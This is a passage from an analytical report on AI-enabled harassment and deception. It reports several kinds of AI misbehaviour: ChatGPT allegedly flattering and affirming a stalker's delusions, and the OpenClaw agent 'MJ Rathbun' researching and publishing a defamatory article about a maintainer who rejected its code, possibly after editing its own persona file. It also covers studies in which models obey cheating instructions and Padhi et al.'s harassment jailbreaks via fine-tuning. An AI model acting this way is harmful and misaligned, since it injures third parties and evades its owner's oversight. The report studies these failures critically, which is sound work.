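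On 28 August 2025 OpenAI deactivated his account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day. The next day it told him that the deactivation had been a mistake, apologized and restored his access. Doe knows this because he had blind-copied her on the emails. The emails quoted in the complaint do not explain what triggered the flag or connect it with her.

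He then wrote to OpenAI demanding his paid subscription back. One email linked to a report that identified Doe by her full name. In another, he said he was writing 215 scientific papers, "so fast I don't even have time to read". According to the complaint, OpenAI treated the matter as a login problem in its reply of 31 August.

Doe wrote to OpenAI on 13 November, naming the man, describing the reports and asking for a permanent ban. She said ChatGPT had made the harassment worse because it let him produce far more material than he could have written alone, and because the material looked authoritative, which confirmed his beliefs. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* mentions three warnings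 that the company reportedly ignored. In the complaint, the three are Doe's message, OpenAI's own flag and the man's emails.

The complaint alleges that he then left her threatening voicemails, and on 31 December used ChatGPT to encode a message suggesting she might be dead, which he sent to her and her relatives. Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, and on 8 April ordered his release because the state had been too slow to move him from jail to a mental health facility. Edelson PC's *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a request for emergency orders against OpenAI, adds that the charges against him were dropped.

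Doe's lawyers asked OpenAI to close her alleged stalker's account, tell her if he tried to return, warn the police and any other victims, and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI agreed to suspend the account and take steps to stop him from opening new ones, but did not commit to the other requests. Futurism reported that OpenAI told a newspaper it was reviewing her filing. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with its reply to Doe in November, unless "the situation" means his release.

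On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. The emergency order did not decide whether her allegations are true or whether OpenAI is liable. OpenAI argued that barring someone from ChatGPT for every purpose could violate their right to free speech, according to *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy whose author relied on his assistant's notes of the hearing. The author agreed that the order raised serious concerns, partly because the man was not there to be heard, but said OpenAI was free to cut him off voluntarily.

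Doe's lawyers present a chat titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of violent planning. In the same post, the blogger guesses that the chat concerned the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women starves the foetus of oxygen. The post offers no innocent explanation for another title, "Violence list expansion", but a title is weak evidence of what a conversation contained.

If the complaint is accurate, this was mostly ordinary use of a chatbot. The complaint does not describe a custom persona or a standing instruction. It points to one lasting change, memory, which it says let GPT-4o recall personal details and reflect a user's beliefs back to him over time. It also blames the model's default behaviour, and notes that OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 for being "overly flattering or agreeable". A ban on cruel personas would therefore probably not have helped Doe. OpenAI's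 usage policies already prohibited harassment and the scoring of people on their social behaviour or personal traits.

Doe's lawyers suggest that OpenAI could have made the model refuse to characterize real, named individuals. This would have prevented the reports, but it would also have prevented the model from writing an honest reference for a former employee or a statement in which Doe described her stalker to the police. A rule against producing diagnoses and numerical character scores of private people would be much narrower. Honest users would lose very little, since a model given only one side of a quarrel cannot produce a reliable score.

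### Why the assistant cannot tell who is in danger

A lawsuit by James Gates, a North Carolina man who says his wife tried to poison him, shows why it is hard to be cautious about one-sided accounts. The alleged mechanism is the same as in harassment cases, though this is not one. Unlike Doe, Gates had read the chat logs. He alleges that ChatGPT affirmed his wife's unfounded fears about him, invented new ones and helped her plan, according to CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him*. OpenAI replied that it had banned her and given information to the police.

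A wife allegedly told ChatGPT that she was asking about poison to protect herself, in case her husband tried to use it on her. A screenshot in his complaint shows ChatGPT's reply that she was asking "for exactly the right reason". Prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for insufficient evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*, so his allegations about her remain unproven.

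A woman in real danger might ask some of the same questions, and the assistant cannot tell her from a harasser. It can avoid confirming the user's account, though, by saying that it has heard only one side and declining to vouch for her motives. It can still tell her how to reach the police or a doctor.

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues compare talking to a chatbot with a game of make-believe, in which the user brings in facts from his own life and both he and the chatbot add to the story. On this view, Doe became a character in a story that her former boyfriend and ChatGPT wrote together. The comparison explains well how these accounts grow, since each report could build on the last. It fits his state of mind less well, because people who play make-believe usually know they are playing, and he allegedly took the results as science. It also doesn't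 apply to her relatives and clients, who had not joined the game.

Voinea and colleagues argue that AI companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harm of this kind, including harm to others, because they can monitor how people use a chatbot and change it after release. AI companies have argued in similar lawsuits that chatbot output is free speech and that they do not directly cause their users' crimes. Courts have yet to settle what the law requires of a company once a victim has notified it.

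### Chatbots that posed as the victim

The case of James Florence involves much more deliberate customization. Florence, a Massachusetts man with a career in software, agreed to plead guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. He admitted the facts of the case in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025).

Between about September 2023 and July 2024, a Plymouth man created at least three chatbots on two platforms using the name, image and personal information of a woman identified as Victim 1. If a stranger asked one of them where she lived, it could give her real home address and invite him over. The U.S. Attorney's Office press release *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade Long Cyberstalking Campaign* describes the bots as programmed to mimic human conversation with users he did not know.

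The persona caused the harm, so Florence did not have to be present once he had written it. The strangers who talked to the bots may not all have realized that the woman had nothing to do with them. The bots therefore deceived these people as well as endangering her, and rules on impersonation address the deception as a separate wrong. Under the test from Mill and Feinberg, this is about as clear as a case can be, because the bots threatened the woman's safety and privacy without her consent, and a bot that gives out a private woman's address as an invitation has no honest use.

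Florence also had a customized assistant that he seems to have kept to himself. Investigators found that the character for Snapchat's My AI chatbot on his account closely resembled Victim 1 in one of her own photographs. If he never showed it to anyone, it is like the private version of the office bot and probably added little to the harm to her. He also used the same photograph in several public accounts, and that did harm her.

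The chatbots were a small part of what he did. He used at least 30 accounts against this one woman, and posted altered nude images, her driving licence and her contact details on at least 15 websites. She received dozens of distressing messages and calls from strangers who had seen material about her online. The statement does not distinguish between strangers who had used a chatbot and those who had seen a photograph. The U.S. Department of Justice announced a nine-year prison sentence and said he had more than a dozen victims over 16 years.

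Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old podcaster from Pennsylvania, faces federal charges of stalking at least 11 women in several states. Authorities announced his arrest in December 2025. Harrison Dupré describes him as an obsessive user of ChatGPT and says screenshots show it affirming his delusions while he threatened his victims and published their personal information. She mentions no custom bot, persona or standing instruction and describes ordinary conversation with an agreeable chatbot, which makes Dadig's case closer to Doe's than to Florence's. The charges concern what he did to the women, and ChatGPT could have affirmed his delusions without causing any of it.

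### What experiments have found

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025) investigated how often models flatter users and whether flattery changes what people do, neither of which court cases can show. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone.

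The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments (they published their analysis plan in advance) with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a non-flattering one. Those who received flattering answers were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more inclined to use the model again, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep it agreeable.

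This is good evidence that an assistant's agreement affects how a user intends to treat the other person in a quarrel. But the participants were ordinary people with ordinary conflicts, and being less willing to apologize is far less serious than stalking. The experiments also measured only short-term effects, so they do not show what happens after months of agreement from an assistant whose memory retains each grievance.

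In *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied whether models will help with harassment over many turns. They simulated exchanges between a harasser and a victim, and tried to break the models' safeguards through memory, planning and fine-tuning. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B produced harassing output in roughly 57% to 64% of attempts without fine-tuning and about 96% with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in about 98% of attempts even without fine-tuning. Insults were the most common result.

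The Llama result suggests that a determined user can remove most of a small open model's resistance by fine-tuning it. Both models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The victims were simulated, so the study measured whether a model will write abuse, not how much a real person would suffer from it.

### Whether they would have done it anyway

A sceptic can reply that people like Florence harass others with whatever is available, and his history supports this. He was using fake accounts against a 15-year-old girl by early 2009. In 2017 he posted a false advertisement in Victim 1's name that invited strangers to contact her for sex, and the chatbots of 2023 served the same purpose.

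The objection also applies strongly to collections of press reports. Harrison Dupré found at least ten cases in which a chatbot had fed someone's fixation on another person. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users and stalking is common, so many stalkers would be using it even if it had no effect on them.

The case of the man who turned on his fiancée is stronger evidence that ChatGPT added to the harm, because as far as she knew he had no history of abuse, mania or delusion. But an illness already developing could have caused both the hours he spent with ChatGPT and his violence.

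But the objection mostly concerns whether someone would have harassed the victim at all, not how much. Suppose a man would have sent 20 abusive messages without an assistant. If the assistant writes the same 20 for him, the harm replaces what he would have done anyway. If he sends 200, 180 are additional. If he still sends 20, but they now go to the victim's employer in the form of clinical reports, the number is unchanged and the harm is probably greater. Doe's claim is of the second and third kinds, so proof that her former boyfriend would have sent her angry emails anyway would not defeat it.

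An assistant might also reduce harassment if some people complain to it instead of contacting the person they are angry with. Underwood's experience suggests the opposite, but a stalking clinic sees only the people for whom venting did not work.

Chat logs are the most immediate source of better evidence. They would show whether the idea of scoring Doe, or of sending the scores to her clients, first appeared in the man's messages or in ChatGPT's replies, and whether ChatGPT ever objected and what he did next. This would help separate encouragement from assistance, but it would not show what he would have done without either.

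To learn whether an assistant adds to harassment or only replaces other means, researchers need a comparison. The man in Doe's case lost access for only about a day in August 2025, which is too short to show anything. His arrest in January took away both his freedom and his chatbot, so their effects can't be separated. A developer could learn more by studying many accounts that it suspended after complaints from victims. If the victims, asked in confidence, report as many messages after the suspension as before, the assistant was probably a substitute for other means. If the messages fall sharply compared with cases where the developer had not yet acted, the assistant was probably adding to them. The developer would have to check that suspended users had not moved to another product.

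Stalking clinics and the police could also record whether an offender used an assistant, then compare how many messages offenders sent and how many relatives or colleagues they contacted in similar cases with and without one. The most obsessive stalkers may be the most likely to use AI, so the comparison would have to account for how each offender behaved beforehand. It would be unethical to randomly assign agreeable assistants to stalkers, but researchers could randomly assign them to people in ordinary quarrels and have the other party rate the messages received.

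## Harm that nobody ordered: combative personas and vague goals

Florence and the man in Doe's lawsuit chose their victims, but an agent can also harm someone its owner has never heard of while doing a job the owner considers useful. That is probably what happened in February 2026, when an agent wrote an article attacking matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh after he turned down its code.

### The rejected code and the article

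Matplotlib keeps its code on GitHub, a website where anyone can propose a change to a project by opening a pull request, which a maintainer then accepts or closes. Shambaugh had found a way to speed up a small part of the library, and he spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than he would have needed to make it himself. He explains that he left the work undone so that a newcomer could learn how to contribute, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026), a reprint of one of his blog posts. Willison (2026) notes that the task was labeled "Good first issue".

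An OpenClaw agent that signed itself MJ Rathbun took the task. Its blog post of 10 February, *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), describes a script that replaced all 52 uses of one function across 20 files. Matplotlib's automatic checks failed almost immediately, because the replacement does not work on arrays of every shape. The agent then reduced the change to three places it had found to be safe, and reported that the operation took 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63, a saving of 36%.

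Shambaugh closed the pull request, saying the task was for human contributors. Matplotlib generally requires a person to be involved in any new code contribution, because reviewing it takes volunteers' time.

The agent kept a log of what it did next, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub and found at least seven accepted contributions of the same kind, including one that made some code 25% faster. It then wrote an article of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy, published it on its own website and posted the link under the closed pull request. In the log, the agent attributed Shambaugh's decision to close the request to "ego and insecurity". It listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned, and its next steps included watching whether he "doubles down".

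Shambaugh had reserved the task for beginners and had not judged the code's speed, so comparing 36% with 25% was irrelevant. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain depended too much on the machine to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

A post complaining that matplotlib turns away code from AI agents would have been accurate. It would have wronged nobody by the test drawn from Mill and Feinberg, even if it had embarrassed Shambaugh. The agent's article was wrongful because the agent invented a discreditable motive for a named volunteer and, according to Shambaugh, also made obvious factual errors in its posts.

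Some readers believed the agent's article. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to the article. The news site Ars Technica then ran a story about the affair that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. The site admitted that an AI tool had generated them and retracted the story.

The agent soon published an apology as well. The blogger DeepakNess quotes a passage in which the agent promises to read projects' policies before contributing. The original article stayed online.

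### What the owner had set up

The owner came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh's post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces much of the owner's account, which describes the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests. At the owner's instruction, it scheduled its own reminders to check for mentions, look for projects and respond to issues.

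The owner also told the agent to create a website, blog frequently about its work and document its engagement on GitHub, which saved the owner from having to read its messages. This instruction may have mattered as much as anything in the persona file, because an agent told to write publicly about its dealings on GitHub will eventually write about the people it deals with there. On this view, the article was a bad way of carrying out a task the owner had set.

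After that, the owner mostly sent messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the owner usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported that people were criticizing its article, the owner wrote "you should act more professional" and, by this account, nothing more. The owner denies ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared. The denial includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say", almost certainly a slip for "did not".

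The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not leak the owner's personal data. This was a sensible precaution, but no comparable safeguard protected the people the agent wrote about.

The owner also switched between models from several providers so that no single company would see everything the agent was doing. One company's model might have searched Shambaugh's record while another's wrote the draft, and neither request would necessarily have looked alarming by itself. Switching models also makes the attack harder to explain afterwards. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists the underlying model as unidentified.

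The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the owner's apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The owner did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after its article about Shambaugh appeared. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its GitHub account went quiet.

### The persona file, line by line

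Shambaugh published the agent's SOUL.md as the owner supplied it. OpenClaw's default version tells the agent that it is not a chatbot and is "becoming someone". This agent's version includes the lines "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" A model playing a programming god is more likely to treat a rejection as an insult than as a routine decision about a beginner's exercise.

Another line calls for strong opinions and no hedging. This can be useful on technical questions, since people who ask which of two methods is faster usually want a direct answer. But writers also hedge to allow for the possibility that the other person had a good reason for what they did, and the article about Shambaugh did little of that.

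The instruction that best fits the attack is "Don't stand down." It continues, "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you. Push back when necessary." The instruction applies only if the agent is right, but the agent has to judge that itself. It could also interpret a person's refusal as bullying. In its log, the agent describes the closed pull request as discrimination and advises fighting back.

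"Call things out" has a more innocent origin. It is followed by a promise to speak up if "you're about to do something dumb" and a request for charm over cruelty. In a conversation with the owner, this is a request for candid advice, but the agent applied it to a stranger on a public blog, much as an instruction to "be blunt and never back down" can carry over from a private chat to a forum.

The file also has instructions to be resourceful and to ask for help only when stuck, which discourage the agent from checking with its owner. Another instruction is to champion free speech. Shambaugh quotes a blogger, Theahura, who suspects that this line and the one about being a god contributed to the agent's behavior, but still calls the file "a very tame configuration". The file contains no jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training.

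A resemblance between a line in the file and the attack is weak evidence that the line caused it, because the model evidently did not follow every line. The file includes instructions that brevity is mandatory and that one sentence is enough when the answer fits in one, but the agent wrote a 1,100-word article.

Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file reads: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." The ban on leaking did not cover Shambaugh's contributions to matplotlib, which were already public. Following the ban on being an asshole requires judging who is behaving badly, and the rest of the file biases that judgement in the agent's favour. An agent that sees the maintainer as a bully and itself as right can treat an exposé as a public service. The rule's last sentence permits anything the first two do not clearly forbid.

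A rule against publishing anything about a named person without the owner's approval would have left much less to interpretation. An approval step in the software would have been even safer.

### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a person wrote it or prompted a chatbot to write it.

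Most of his evidence for the first explanation comes from the agent's activity on GitHub. The Shamblog describes how he reconstructed it with help from a reader, Robert Lehmann. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. That period includes the pull request, the attack, which was published eight hours in, and the apology. The long posts followed one another too quickly for a person to have researched and written them, and they read like AI prose. The owner's statement, by contrast, has spelling mistakes and wanders from point to point.

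Shambaugh also argues that the agent did not behave as if a troll were directing it, since it apologized and attacked nobody else. And no one had much reason to expect an article about a closed pull request to become news.

For the second explanation, Shambaugh points out that the owner is anonymous and may have invented the whole account, including the persona file. The owner could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours, and took six days to come forward. Money was also a possible motive, because someone created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN within an hour or two of the story going viral, though Shambaugh thinks this was probably the work of opportunists with no connection to the owner.

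The argument that a human posed as the agent relies mainly on precedent. No agent was known to have done such a thing before, and a Tsinghua University study estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

The activity record is good evidence against an impostor, since nobody stays awake and posts at regular intervals for 59 hours, but it is much weaker evidence against an owner who gave one order. If the owner had typed "write something about this guy" on Tuesday night, the agent would have produced the same article just as quickly during the same 59 hours. Shambaugh accepts this in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, where he says that the attack took only an hour or two of that time and that someone could have steered the agent for part of it.

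Shambaugh's figures make an undirected attack 3.75 times as likely as a directed one (75 divided by 20). The activity record does little to distinguish the two, so that ratio must come from the apology, the lack of an obvious motive and the owner's denial. The owner had every reason to deny directing the attack. The agent commented that the owner's guidance about arguing with maintainers came only after the incident, but the comment is muddled about who deployed the agent, and Shambaugh advises against relying on it. His estimate is reasonable, but someone who trusted the owner less could accept the same facts and consider the two explanations almost equally likely.

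The owner's private messages to the agent would probably show whether the owner ordered the attack, but they are not public. Shambaugh thinks the answer matters less than people suppose, because personalized defamation is now easy to produce either way. That is true for the person defamed, but the answer matters more for deciding what to do about it. If the owner ordered the attack, this was ordinary harassment with a new tool, and existing rules against harassment cover it. If nobody ordered it, those rules may not apply to the owner at all, and prevention depends on how people configure and supervise agents.

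### When an agent edits its own persona

Even if the agent acted alone, the owner may not have written the instructions that led to its behavior. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md describes the file as the agent's own to change, and small edits can build on one another. An agent that argues on a forum might add a note to push back harder, argue more fiercely the next time and then strengthen the note. Shambaugh compares this to a random walk, in which many small steps can lead far from the starting point without anyone choosing the destination.

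The owner suggests that something like this happened. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, quotes a passage from the owner's post. In it, the owner cannot say which model added or changed some of the lines, and finds "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" particularly interesting. The owner assumes the file drifted after the agent joined Moltbook, where it would have read posts from many other agents.

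The file itself gives mixed evidence. Shambaugh thinks "Your a scientific programming God!" and the misspelt "1st ammendment" sound human, while many other lines sound like AI. In the copy he published, only the line "Don't stand down" has curly apostrophes. The owner's statement also has them, but the agent's posts have straight ones. This suggests that the line came from a different source than the lines around it, possibly the owner's word processor, though some models also produce curly apostrophes.

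Shambaugh's 75% estimate therefore covers two possibilities. The owner may have written a combative file and been careless about the result, or written a milder file that the agent then changed. Shambaugh thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between.

The distinction affects what the owner is to blame for. An owner who writes "don't let humans bully you" and then lets an agent publish articles unread has created a fairly obvious risk, and has done more to cause harm than one who wrote only "have opinions." But the file also included an instruction to inform the user of any change. If the agent followed it, the owner knew about the new lines and kept them. If it didn't, the owner was running a program that could rewrite its own instructions and wasn't checking them. Either way, the owner failed to supervise the agent, and Feinberg's definition of harm covers omissions as well as acts.

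Self-editing also spreads responsibility more widely. OpenClaw's developers chose a default file that invites changes, model providers supplied the systems that wrote those changes, and strangers on Moltbook may have influenced them without knowing it. The owner could have followed the whole process by keeping dated copies of the file and comparing them, but none of the other parties could. Shambaugh asked for the file's history before the owner came forward, and that history would still be the best evidence of who wrote what.

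In its comment, the agent defends its owner by arguing that a boss who corrects a subordinate only after bad behaviour is less responsible than one who urged restraint beforehand. This seems backwards. The agent also asks what an owner can do to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. This owner could have stopped the program, deleted the article or removed the agent's ability to publish. The owner knew within days that the agent had attacked a real person, yet the article stayed up. Responsibility for that does not depend on who wrote the persona file or how it became combative.

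### Getting dishonesty without asking for it

The owner of MJ Rathbun had nothing obvious to gain from an attack on Shambaugh, so inattention is a better explanation than hidden intent. In other cases, vague instructions let a user benefit from bad conduct without having to request it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

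In the basic task, participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while the others had a simple program report for them, which they instructed in one of three ways.

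| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Program, by rules | Stated which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Program, by examples | Chose one of three sets of sample reports to train it | About 50% |
| Program, by goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

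The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

A participant who wants to cheat by setting rules has to spell out the lie, for example that a roll of 1 should become a 6. With the dial, he only moves a pointer towards profit. The program then picks a target total between 35 and 60 based on the setting and alters individual reports at random until they add up to it. The participant gets the money without choosing a false number. Köbis and colleagues explain the result by moral cost, the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest or being seen that way by others. Setting a goal reduces that discomfort because the user can tell himself that he asked only for profit.

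Part of the difference may come from the scoring. The dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only one as honest, so a participant who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time, close to the 15% they observed. Someone who carelessly left the pointer in the middle would have counted as a partial cheat. However, the main results held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The effect is probably real, but less precise than "15% honest" suggests.

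Köbis and colleagues also mention cases outside the laboratory. A ride-sharing company's profit-maximizing algorithm urged drivers to relocate, which created artificial surge prices. Rent-setting software marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" engaged in unlawful price fixing. A review-writing tool turned users' vague guidance into specific false claims. These systems harmed passengers, tenants and readers, who had not set the goals.

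A standing instruction such as "always get me the best outcome" can work like the dial. It sounds harmless, and the user may never learn what the assistant said to get that outcome. But written instructions do not always have the dial's effect. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die-roll task in ordinary language, only about a quarter classified their own instructions as asking for any cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. They asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents, though in a later experiment on taxes, participants asked for slightly more from machines.

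Users can also get dishonest behavior by choosing an agent with a record of dishonesty. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people who saw agents' past reports preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an older experiment on sharing money by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people tended to choose the human agents who would give away least. But as its title indicates, the paper itself found the opposite effect in a game where a group has to cooperate to avoid a shared loss, so delegation does not always make people behave worse.

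### Whether the agent refuses

A person can refuse a dishonest instruction. Köbis and colleagues gave written instructions to 975 people, whom they paid to comply, and gave the same kind of instructions to language models. Both people and models almost always obeyed requests for honesty. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Many of the people reported honestly instead, although it cost them money.

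The researchers repeated the comparison with a task in which cheating hurt someone else. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a tax. Models carried out about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully.

This matters because people's reluctance to help with harm has long protected third parties, even when they didn't know it. A landlord who wants to frighten a tenant with invented legal threats may find that his secretary objects, or at least asks whether he means it. If an AI assistant writes the letter without question, the tenant loses that protection.

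The researchers also tested whether reminders would make the models less willing to cheat. They tried a general statement that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, a specific one that inaccurate reports of die rolls are dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each either in the system message or at the end of the user's instructions. Any of these reminders made GPT-4 mostly honest. In the die-roll task, the other three models still mostly cheated unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's instructions. Milder reminders in that position worked better in the tax task than in the die-roll task, except with Llama.

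"Don't be an asshole" resembles the general statement because it names a kind of bad conduct and leaves the model to decide what counts. The experiments therefore give some reason to expect such a rule to fail where an explicit ban might succeed. The comparison is loose, because misreporting a die roll for a few cents is very different from attacking a stranger. The four models are also old, and current ones may refuse more often.

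### How much is the persona and how much the model

Köbis and colleagues varied the instructions and the models, but did not test how giving a model a personality affects the way it treats people. The harassment simulations by Padhi, Lu and colleagues come closer to testing this. Customizing the model had a large effect on Llama, but Gemini already behaved so badly without customization that it could hardly have become worse.

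In Shambaugh's case, the persona file seems important because its themes recur in the agent's log, where the agent describes a refusal as an injustice and recommends fighting back. But the file contains nothing about maintainers, blog posts or research into anyone's past, all of which the model supplied. One commenter on Hacker News points out that open-source programmers have long written furious posts about rejected changes, and models learn from what such people write. The agent may have imitated those posts once the file had led it to act as a wronged contributor.

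Another commenter there argues that the agent's values were fine but it had its facts wrong. On this view, AI companies train models to object to hypocrisy and discrimination, and this agent did so after misunderstanding why Shambaugh had closed the request. This is partly right, because reading the project's policy first would probably have helped. But even if the agent had understood the policy correctly, it would have learned nothing from it about Shambaugh's insecurities.

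Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an article if someone asked for it on their own websites. If he is right, the outcome also depended on how OpenClaw connects to a model, or on which model the owner was using that night. A private user's persona is not always necessary for this kind of harm. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents being tested had pressured a real maintainer.

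There may be no correct percentage of the attack to assign to each cause. Suppose agents attack maintainers at the following invented rates.

| Attacks per 1,000 rejected pull requests | Cautious model | Permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral persona | 0 | 1 |
| Combative persona | 1 | 20 |

When an owner gives a combative persona to a permissive model, changing either the persona or the model would prevent 19 of the 20 attacks. This doesn't mean that each causes a separate 95% of the harm, because most of the attacks require both. Neither the owner who chose the persona nor the developer who made the model permissive can excuse that choice by blaming the other.

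Researchers could estimate the real rates by rerunning the rejection on a private copy of GitHub with a fictional maintainer. They would keep the model, the tools and the closed pull request the same, and vary only the persona file. One group of runs would use OpenClaw's default file and another MJ Rathbun's. Further groups could omit "Don't stand down" or add an outright ban on writing about named people. They would then repeat the runs with other models, including any the owner could identify.

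Measuring the rate of attacks would take many runs, because attacks are probably rare. If an agent attacks nobody in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 runs without an attack, for example, the rate could still be 1%. At that rate, if a thousand such agents each had one pull request rejected a week, they could make about ten attacks a week.

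## Personas that deceive the people they meet

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did not hide that it was an AI, but other people configure assistants to pass as human or as a specific person. Whether such a persona deceives anyone depends on who reads its output.

A character that a user invents for herself does not deceive her. Voinea and colleagues mention Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who customized ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend and called it Leo. She said she did not believe he was real, although his effects on her life were. Voinea and colleagues draw a comparison with make-believe, and in those terms Ayrin knew she was playing a game. If a man gave the same persona an account on a dating site, the messages might be identical, but a woman who answered one would not know it was make-believe. She would take Leo's invented past as fact about someone she might meet.

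A persona shown to strangers can copy a real person, invent one or stand in for the user.

| Persona | What a stranger may wrongly believe | Who else it can wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a real person | That the person is speaking, or has approved the copy | The person copied and her family |
| Invented person | That someone with this life and these experiences exists | People whose experiences it borrows, and the community it joins |
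| Stand-in for the user | That the user wrote, read or meant the words | Anyone whose private information it passes on |

### Copies of real people

James Florence gave chatbots the name and address of a woman he was stalking, and the strangers who believed the chatbots became a danger to her too. A chatbot that copies a real person can also wrong people even if nobody is deceived.

In October 2024, Drew Crecente woke to a Google Alert about his daughter Jennifer Ann. Her former boyfriend had murdered her in Austin, Texas, in 2006, during her last year of high school. *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* (Loh) reports that someone had made a chatbot of her on Character.AI without her father's consent. According to NDTV, it used her full name and a yearbook photo, with an invented biography that made her a video game journalist. Crecente said he wanted "a big flashing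 red stop button".

According to the Daily Dot, the bot received 69 inquiries before it was removed, while the most popular characters on the site had more than 20 million. Crecente also wrote to the company to demand that it block any further attempt to recreate her.

Because the website described the bot as an "AI character", few visitors can have thought they were talking to Jennifer Crecente herself. But they may have believed she was a living journalist, or that her family had agreed to the bot. Her father was not deceived about any of this, so a clearer label would not have helped him.

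The difficult question under the test drawn from Mill and Feinberg is whether the bot damaged anyone's interests or only caused distress. Philosophers disagree about whether the dead can be harmed, but her father's complaint does not depend on the answer. Like the parents in Feinberg's hit-and-run example, he has his own interest at stake, and the bot told strangers false things about his daughter.

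A family's objection is not enough to rule out every chatbot of a dead person, though. Biographers and satirists write about dead people without asking their relatives, and a classroom chatbot of Napoleon wrongs nobody. Jennifer Crecente's case is different because she was a private person, and a friendly expert on video games would have worked just as well under an invented name.

Mourners sometimes make their own "griefbots", chatbots that imitate someone who has died. Voinea and colleagues quote one user who "just wanted to pretend it was really him". If the user keeps the griefbot private, it mainly affects the user, although other relatives might still mind.

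A convincing copy of a person also needs a lot of material about them, and that material usually mentions other people. *Who are you?* (2026) studied an AI that imitated a particular person in a chat. A facilitator watched every session and could stop it if the AI revealed something like a friend's name, but someone who makes a copy at home has no facilitator to do this.

### Invented people on ChangeMyView

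On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers who said they were from the University of Zurich ran accounts there that posted comments without disclosing that AI had written them. They described the experiment in an anonymous abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

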